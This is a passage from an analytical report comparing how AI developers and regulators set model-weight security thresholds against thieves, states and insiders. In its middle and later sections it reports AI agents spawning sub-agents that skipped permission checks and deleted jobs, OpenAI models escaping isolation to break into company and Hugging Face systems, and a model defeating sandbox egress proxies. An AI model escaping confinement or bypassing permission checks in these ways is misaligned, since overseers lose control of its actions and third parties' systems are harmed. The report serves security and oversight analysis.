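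The disagreement depends partly on who counts as an insider. Version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, that could describe a technician who services a server running Claude. The technician would then be out of scope and there would be no breach, but the promise would also exclude many people Anthropic does not employ. But the definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests it covers only Anthropic's own staff. That supports the critics' reading, and the employee's reply also put at least some partner staff in scope.

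If those technicians are in scope, protecting against them is difficult. The cheap attack on confidential computing by Chuang and colleagues requires physical access, which a technician has. The technician would still have to attach the equipment unnoticed and get the data past the cloud company's guards and monitoring. The critics showed that the promise was ambiguous and probably hard to keep, but they did not prove a breach, because the controls that Anthropic and its partners use are mostly secret.

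### Version 3.0 drops the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for all frontier developers. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most routine operations by capable states, is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

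The general commitment to pause training is gone too. Two narrower commitments to delay replace it, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which at that point meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead.
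- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed until it matches their protections.

Neither commitment applies in a close race where one competitor has weak security. Such a race is likely, and it is when a developer is most tempted to skip security work. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the July version says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

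Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly on safety, and the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

That judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to drop a promise about ASL-4. Version 2.2 described ASL-4 as protection against state-level attackers, which could have meant something close to SL4, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. But Anthropic expected to need more than ASL-4 for the most capable models, so the commitment might eventually have required SL5. Anthropic could also have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

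Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace. This argument is weaker for theft than for some other risks. If a state can steal an equally good model from a competitor, Anthropic does the world little good by protecting its own. But if Anthropic has the best model, its security largely determines whether a state can get one that good, so a competitor's carelessness doesn't justify leaving Anthropic's model exposed.

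In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi, who often criticises AI companies, approved of the rewrite for naming SL4 and for recommending protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. The new policy is more open than the old one about which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but it no longer obliges Anthropic to stop them.

### What version 3.4 asks for at each threshold

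The July 2026 version has four model capability thresholds. Only some of them concern theft:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
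| Carry out sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it | Monitoring, with the results in its risk reports | Restrictions on the model, code review and monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and AI analysis of detailed internal logs | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the second row, Anthropic recommends protection against states but plans only to maintain a standard designed mainly for criminals.

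In the fourth row, the suggested level, SL4, is too low for the recommended goal, which is that theft should not make any group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states". A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, and defending against such an operation calls for SL5.

If governments agreed to a credible industry-wide safety regime, the policy also would not require a developer to defend against anyone bound by it. This could save a great deal of money, but spying is easy to deny. A state could sign the agreement, follow its safety rules and still steal weights, unless the agreement covered theft and somebody could detect it.

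Anthropic has also changed the model capability thresholds. By July, it would treat the research threshold as met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Another way to meet the threshold was for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. This second test would not be met if AI did much more of the work but overall progress stayed steady. Such changes can delay stronger security requirements even when the policy's description of attackers stays the same.

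In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi worries about this. He expects leading developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants developers to be much slower to change them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also expects developers to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the policy is a better guide to how Anthropic thinks than to what it will do on a given date.

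None of the four thresholds covers hacking. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's second risk report, calls hacking the biggest driver of change in that document, although it has no chapter, rating or threshold there. The gap in version 2.2 therefore remains, and the models are now much better at hacking.

### What the risk reports disclose

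Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and lists ten notable controls on access to the weights. They fall into three groups:

- **Getting in.** Only approved software runs on employees' devices, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations.
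- **Reaching the weights.** A second employee must approve access, and the network separates systems of different sensitivity.
- **Getting the weights out.** Limits on outgoing data slow down a large transfer, technical rules stop anyone from saving weights in unapproved cloud storage, and a central monitoring system looks for unusual activity.

These measures are sensible, and several match RAND's lists. They would have made the theft imagined in the first section much harder, because it relied on stolen logins, a loosely guarded copy and a slow transfer. But Anthropic did not publish the limit on outgoing data, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. None of the ten controls involves inspecting equipment for tampering or vetting staff, though the company says it plans for physical and supply chain attacks.

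In February 2026, Anthropic again put targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders out of scope, but it added a different reason. In 2025 it had argued that its models would not help such attackers much. Now it wrote that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This was more candid, because Anthropic was acknowledging that it lacked the protection rather than implying that the protection was unnecessary.

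The August report, which runs to 186 pages, kept the same limits. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop states that use new chains of zero-days. It expects the problem to get harder for three reasons:

- Anthropic keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies.
- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.
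- Stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off easier ways to use a model without safeguards, such as distillation or poorly checked accounts.

The last of these is a side effect of better defences against distillation. If a state can no longer learn enough from a model's answers, the weights are worth more to it, so the developer should expect more attempts to steal them.

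The August report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the weaknesses would help attackers, but readers cannot judge how serious those weaknesses are.

Another disclosure raises doubts about monitoring. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions, which a careful thief would avoid. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all AI use on such clusters.

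The report also revealed Model 2, an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic plans to use only internally. thezvi thinks it is probably the best model in the world and that its theft would be extremely bad, and he objects that Anthropic still protects it only to ASL-3. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of copies and removes the need to serve customers, but it does not change which attackers the defences can stop. It also makes a theft more valuable, because the thief could not buy access to anything as good.

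### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for about two weeks.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, according to ai.rud.is. Nobody reached the weights or any customer data. The incident was unauthorised use of a model, so it does not show that Anthropic failed to meet ASL-3 security, which concerns theft of the weights.

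Distillation was a more realistic danger. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they significantly improve another model. Over two weeks, that is about 30 transcripts an hour, which a simple program could manage. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk of weapons misuse low, and thezvi agrees but thinks distillation was by far the greater worry.

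The incident also shows that a fast response helps only after somebody notices the problem. Two weeks is more than enough time to send out a compressed copy of the weights at one megabyte per second. Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold weights more closely than a contractor's platform, but outsiders have no figures for how quickly it would detect a theft.

A second failure involving contractors lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for all the contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models, about 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic checked the saved conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, nobody noticed for eleven months that the filters were off, which is a reason to want independent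 tests of the controls on the weights.

### Hardening in 2026 and the November delay

Anthropic had already concluded that its defences were falling behind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract "well-resourced attackers". The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

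As part of this effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights. It also set computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that has not been allowed. Anthropic did not add any attackers to its scope, but both changes help against states and insiders as well as criminals. A developer can therefore become considerably more secure without reaching the next attacker threshold.

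Progress on the strongest protections has been slower. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it can revise, Anthropic postponed the deadline for its research into extreme security from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on the general hardening first. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to test how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on matching these measures with physical security, a gap that an OC5 attacker would be likely to exploit.

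The roadmap sets July 1, 2027 as the target for completing a "strong majority" of the general improvements. It also says models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if both dates hold, the model that most needs protection could arrive several months before the work is finished.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off work on more capable models. Amodei said no specific incident had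 prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The delay resembles the pause in the 2025 policy, but that pause would have stopped training until Anthropic met a defined security standard, while this delay began with a planned length. Amodei also called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. These rules would be close to Anthropic's old commitment but would apply to every developer, which would remove the company's objection to pausing alone.

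Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary access, tighten limits on outgoing data and fix known weaknesses, but not to put up shielded buildings or obtain new chips, which the SL5 Task Force expects to take years. Nobody can steal the new model during the delay because it doesn't exist yet. Mythos 5 and Model 2 already exist, so the delay helps protect them only to the extent that the security staff finish improvements in that time.

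## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the regulators: where each sets the line

Anthropic publishes a list of the attackers it does and does not try to stop. Few other developers are as explicit, although many have safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, and OpenAI mostly lists security measures. The laws in Europe and California largely leave developers to decide which attackers to defend against.

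### Google DeepMind: a security level for each ability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of its model capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The company first recommended security levels for these thresholds in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of the framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

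| What a model can do | Recommended level | Reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | These people are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Make high-impact cyberattacks much more harmful | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the harm |
| Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
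| Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | SL3 | The speed-up comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | None given |

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and test attacks that imitate well-resourced groups. RAND puts these attackers in OC3 and designed SL3 to stop them, so a reader who saw only the list of attackers could easily mistake Level 2+ for SL3. However, Google DeepMind describes Level 2+ only as addressing the risk from these attackers.

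Google DeepMind also adopts RAND's goals without its lists of measures. This is reasonable, because RAND never meant the lists to be a standard, but recommending SL4 therefore does not commit the company to four independent layers or special-purpose hardware. The company's framework mentions isolating the weights, strengthening data centre security and leaving attackers fewer ways in.

The argument about weapons is that the people the model would help most could not steal it. That is probably true, but someone else could steal the weights and post them online, which is also a problem with Anthropic's insider exception.

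The argument about hacking is easier to dispute. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model but thinks the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. If downloadable models catch up within months, expensive security does protect the model's lead only for those months. But a state could use a stolen model in secret, and defenders cannot adapt to flaws they don't know it has found. Even if AI has shortened the time that zero-days stay secret, a state with the best model for a few months could find a stock of flaws that it could still use after downloadable models catch up.

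### Why automated AI research calls for the most protection

A model that can do a research team's work can help its owner build better models. Google DeepMind expects that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly build models with abilities far beyond the others in its table. If nobody had an effective defence against those models, the result could be catastrophic, so the framework recommends exceptional security despite the drawbacks.

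The attackers with the most computing power are states and large companies. SL4 is one level below what is needed to stop the top-priority state operation that such a model would probably attract, as is Anthropic's recommendation for a similar ability.

The lower recommendation of SL3 for a model that only speeds up research depends on the thief getting only the weights. A thief who also took the software and working methods around the model would get more of the speed-up. Those files are much smaller than the weights, and Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed that one employee can take confidential designs out of a company.

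Under the framework, Google DeepMind formally assesses a new model against these thresholds before first releasing it outside the company, but a thief could steal the model before the release. The company also sets earlier alert thresholds and may apply protections before a model reaches a critical level. If the alerts work, this shortens the time a model goes without those protections.

### Whether one company's security matters alone

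Google DeepMind argues that its protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 35%. If all five do the same, it falls to 5%.

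This is a good argument for common rules but, like Anthropic's similar argument, a weaker excuse for a company whose model is well ahead.

Google DeepMind's framework goes further than the argument supports by letting the company continue with a model that lacks the recommended security if it judges the existing level adequate, for example because that level matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer used this exception, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve first. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes Level 2+ but objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

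### OpenAI: a list of measures and a promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

At High, OpenAI requires the same list of security practices in all three areas:

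- It limits access to what each job requires, with strong login checks.
- More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- It buys hardware and software from reputable sources and keeps checking its suppliers.
- Staff monitor systems around the clock.
- Outside auditors regularly test the controls.

These practices are sound, and OpenAI aligns them with general standards such as NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the SL5 standard. But the framework describes the attacker only as "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that covers both an amateur and a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI also requires detailed threat models, so its security team may well have chosen an attacker threshold, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

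OpenAI also requires the same list of controls for models that might attract different thieves. A terrorist group might want a model that helps novices make known weapons, while a rival government might want one that speeds up AI research.

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond at this level. The promise is stronger than anything in Google DeepMind's framework, but OpenAI alone decides what the standard contains and when a model meets it.

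OpenAI, too, may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under Google DeepMind's exception, its security only has to be adequate, and matching others' security can be enough.

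### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

The promise to halt faced its first test in the summer of 2026. During internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Meanwhile, a separate model, Astra, was approaching the Critical threshold for hacking.

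- **August 7:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including better encryption and protection of weights, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet them.
- **August 18:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold.
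- **August 28:** OpenAI restarted a large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
- **September 1:** OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **September 3:** The company released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, among the steps it took to secure development.

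Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it applied on August 7, OpenAI arguably should have halted all development of Astra, but it paused only some. If it applied on September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, the new controls were already in place. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still planning the changes, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress.

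None of the four announcements names the attacker that the new security controls should stop. According to the September 1 announcement, a model like Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. A thief who copied the weights would be a malicious user, but OpenAI's account checks and monitoring would not cover them.

Some of the new controls would still help against theft. OpenAI designed its network isolation so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. That would obstruct an outside hacker as well as a misbehaving model, but it would do less against a technician with physical access or an employee allowed to copy the weights.

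OpenAI has also accepted monitoring that, by its own estimate, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model work it covers. Testers measured a slowdown of less than 20% for confidential computing with the right settings, so overhead alone is a poor reason to reject that technology.

Astra also makes isolation harder to rely on. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2026), Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, a test using targets of the kind used to confine software. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one. Astra's 10 included one of three egress proxies, which are programs that control outgoing traffic. This is a reason to enforce the limit on outgoing data in hardware, as RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose.

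By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing protection in three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. These stages follow the model's life cycle, but a threshold based on attackers would also have to cover people who never use the model through OpenAI.

### Meta and xAI

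xAI named an attacker in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The company, now part of SpaceX, wrote that its security was sufficient to prevent theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". This excludes states more clearly than Google DeepMind's wording does, but it gives no budget or team size. A lone criminal and a well-funded crime syndicate are both motivated and non-state.

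Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 did not specify which attackers its security measures should defend against. For a model at its critical risk level, Meta promised to stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect against hacking as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition allows a weaker defence when a stronger one would cost too much, so a company could meet the standard while knowing that a state could still steal the model.

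### The European code: who counts as an expected attacker

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

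The Code requires each signatory to write a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. This comes closer to requiring an explicit attacker threshold than any of the company policies above.

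The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, set RAND's SL3 goal as the minimum and mentioned SL4 and SL5 as possible higher goals. SL3 is aimed at well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders. The final Code dropped the reference to RAND. A sample safety framework from METR also asks for security that meets at least the SL3 goal, so a fixed minimum was workable. Without one, two signatories can both comply while preparing for very different attackers.

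The final text may reach further in another respect, because its "other expected threat actors" could include states, although it does not name them. Google DeepMind writes that states might be interested in a model with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic's risk reports discuss state attackers at length, so either company would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them. Under the Code, the developer still writes the goal, and the Commission has not settled whether a developer that acknowledges an attacker must stop it.

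Google DeepMind's Level 2+, introduced nine months after the Code, covers insiders and non-state outsiders, the two groups that the Code names. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, organises its security measures under almost the same headings as the Code's appendix:

- For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, approval by several people and inspections of the buildings.
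- For software that can reach the weights, it limits who may use it and how fast.
- For insiders, it lists screening, monitoring for unusual activity and blocking outgoing traffic by default.
- For assurance, it lists test attacks and outside audits.

The document does not grade an attacker, but it is a public summary, so the full version for regulators may contain a more specific Security Goal.

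The Code also exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Downloadable models catch up quickly, so the commitment could lapse for a typical model within half a year of its release. The exemption makes sense as long as the comparison covers specific skills as well as general ability.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes to it, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

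A model that a developer keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may be the one a state most wants. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could police the security of such a model.

### California: the developer's own words become binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

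That phrase doesn't specify an attacker, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. But the law makes whatever the developer writes enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A company that promised to stop routine state operations could be penalised for falling short, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to provide "layered controls". The law therefore gives companies reason to describe their existing defences honestly, but also to avoid ambitious promises.

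OpenAI's framework under SB 53, its governance document, describes controls in general terms. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. California may therefore be unable to penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise, which is its strongest commitment.

SB 53 also does little to reveal thefts. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report it. The European Code is stricter: signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

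### The White House accord

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

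These deadlines determine who checks a company and when, but they do not specify which attacker its defences should be checked against. The January standards could specify one. If they require only that a company has controls and follows them, an auditor could approve a firm whose defences stop only criminals. Naming an OC grade would require the auditor to judge whether the controls are strong enough, which is harder but more useful. OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, so at least one signatory supports binding rules in principle.

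### The thresholds side by side

| Developer or rule | Attacker named | Trigger | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that target it | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind, Level 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | Severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | Company policy, with exceptions |
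| Google DeepMind, SL3 and SL4 | RAND's OC3 and OC4, by reference | AI research speeds up substantially (SL3) or is fully automated (SL4) | Company policy, with exceptions; SL4 depends on the whole field |
| OpenAI, High | "External and internal adversaries" | A significant increase in an existing danger | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Critical | None stated | A new kind of severe danger | Company policy; halt until controls are specified |
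| Meta (2025) | None | High or critical risk | Company policy |
| xAI (2025) | "A motivated non-state actor" | None; covers critical model information | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it binds |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | More than 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Yes, but the developer chooses the level |
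| White House accord | None in the deadlines announced on December 3 | Applies to companies that sign | Voluntary |

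## The December 2026 security reviews and the dispute over the right target

On December 4, 2026, the day after the White House announced its deadlines for outside auditors, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI remained highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders, according to Reuters' account in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

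Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has studied the two developers' security, gave much the same rating on the record. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) quotes her as saying the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a state like China.

Anthropic disputed the story's description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had told the same newspaper, for an article on espionage, that it protected its technology "as a matter of national importance".

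*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that earlier article. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs monitoring its own staff. It also told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more. Some of these applicants probably wanted only a salary, but getting an agent hired is one of the attacks that RAND thought only states were likely to manage. So a company rated near SL3 may already be preparing for some attacks from the grades above.

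### What a rating made from outside can show

An outsider can rule a level out more easily than confirm it. RAND's levels are cumulative, so one serious gap puts a developer below a level, and Anthropic's own documents disclose two. Its security standard doesn't cover employees who can reach the weights, although SL3 requires stopping insiders. It also doesn't cover states that target the company, which rules out SL4. Anyone who had read these documents could have concluded "just below SL3" without inspecting the company. A company may stop more attackers than it promises to, but Anthropic has also written that it lacks the stronger defences.

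OpenAI has published no comparable list of attackers, so its rating depends more on what the reviewers learned privately.

Whether a developer is at SL3 or slightly below it depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as whether any researcher can read the weights file directly, whether a second person really approves every change to sensitive code, and how much data can leave a research server in a day. A reviewer without access may rate a company too low by missing a defence it keeps secret, or too high by missing a weakness. The agreement between Rosen and the two unnamed people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three may have relied on the same RAND work.

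The dispute over access therefore affects the less important half of the rating. It leaves room for doubt about SL3 but hardly any about SL4, at least for Anthropic.

Outsiders can also try to break in. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, reports that hired testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' products. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in at OpenAI that was part of a bug-hunting programme. Neither account mentions access to weights, but staff discuss their methods on systems like Slack, and the hacker who got into OpenAI's messages in 2023 took details of its technology.

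A successful break-in proves that one route was open, but failed attempts prove much less. If testers make ten independent attempts and all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10). To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 5%, they would need 59 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

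Giving reviewers access to developers' internal systems would answer Anthropic's objection. On the day the story appeared, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have this access so that they could assess models and safety measures. He was talking about AI that improves itself, but the same access would let a reviewer check how the weights are protected.

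### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has the most detailed plan for reaching SL5 soon. Nevo proposes a government programme lasting two to three years, led by the White House National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It has five parts:

| Area | Example of the work | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rewrite insecure code and prove mathematically that critical programs behave as designed | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
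| Hardware | Pass government anti-tampering technology to chip makers | Several agencies, with a civilian one running test facilities |
| Staff | Develop screening for people with sensitive access, with changes to employment law if necessary | The federal cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies |
| Buildings | Build small pilot centres for running models, then full-scale secure data centres | Defense or Energy Department |
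| Operations | Attack the developers' systems every quarter, as a hostile state would | National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and CIA |

The best argument for the sprint is that strong security takes years to build, and a crisis may not leave enough time. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would require investment well beyond the default path, starting immediately. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. A sprint that began in January 2027 would end in 2029 at the earliest, about two years after the date by which Anthropic thinks models could plausibly automate top research teams.

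Nevo argues that preparing does not slow AI progress, because developers would not have to use the new tools until a model became strategically important. Even before the programme finished, the pilot centres could provide emergency protection for a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

The obvious objection is cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which would be wasted if AI models never developed the feared abilities or if downloadable models soon had them too. The objection is weaker against the rest of the plan, because pilots, screening rules and better chips cost much less and would also improve security at SL3 and SL4.

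### If AI speeds up AI research

Nevo does not specify which abilities would justify switching SL5 on. Some AI safety researchers would do so for a model that makes AI research ten times faster. They think the developer would then need SL5 for the weights and, soon afterwards, equally strong protection for its algorithmic insights and against unauthorised use of the model inside the company. Protection against unauthorised use would cover a spy who runs weapons research on the developer's own chips without copying the weights.

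They reason that a lead is worth more when research is faster. A six-month lead is normally worth six months of progress. If research is going ten times faster, it is worth five years of progress at the old pace, and a thief could gain much of that at once.

"Ten times faster" is ambiguous, though. It could mean that AI progress is ten times faster, or only that the developer has ten times as much research labour. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour helps less without more chips. Suppose progress depends equally on both, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Ten times the labour with the same chips then speeds research up by a factor of about 3.2, and a six-month lead is worth 19 months instead of five years. At least one supporter would want SL5 even then.

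A shortage of chips would also limit a thief. A state that stole the weights but had few spare chips would gain the equivalent of an enormous research staff without the computing power to run its experiments. This weakens the argument only when the thief is short of chips.

Supporters of this view expect even SL5 to be enough only for a while. RAND's top grade of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state that believed years of progress were at stake could spend several times that. They expect developers to need protection against attacks larger than any yet attempted.

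### Holding a file in daily use for two years

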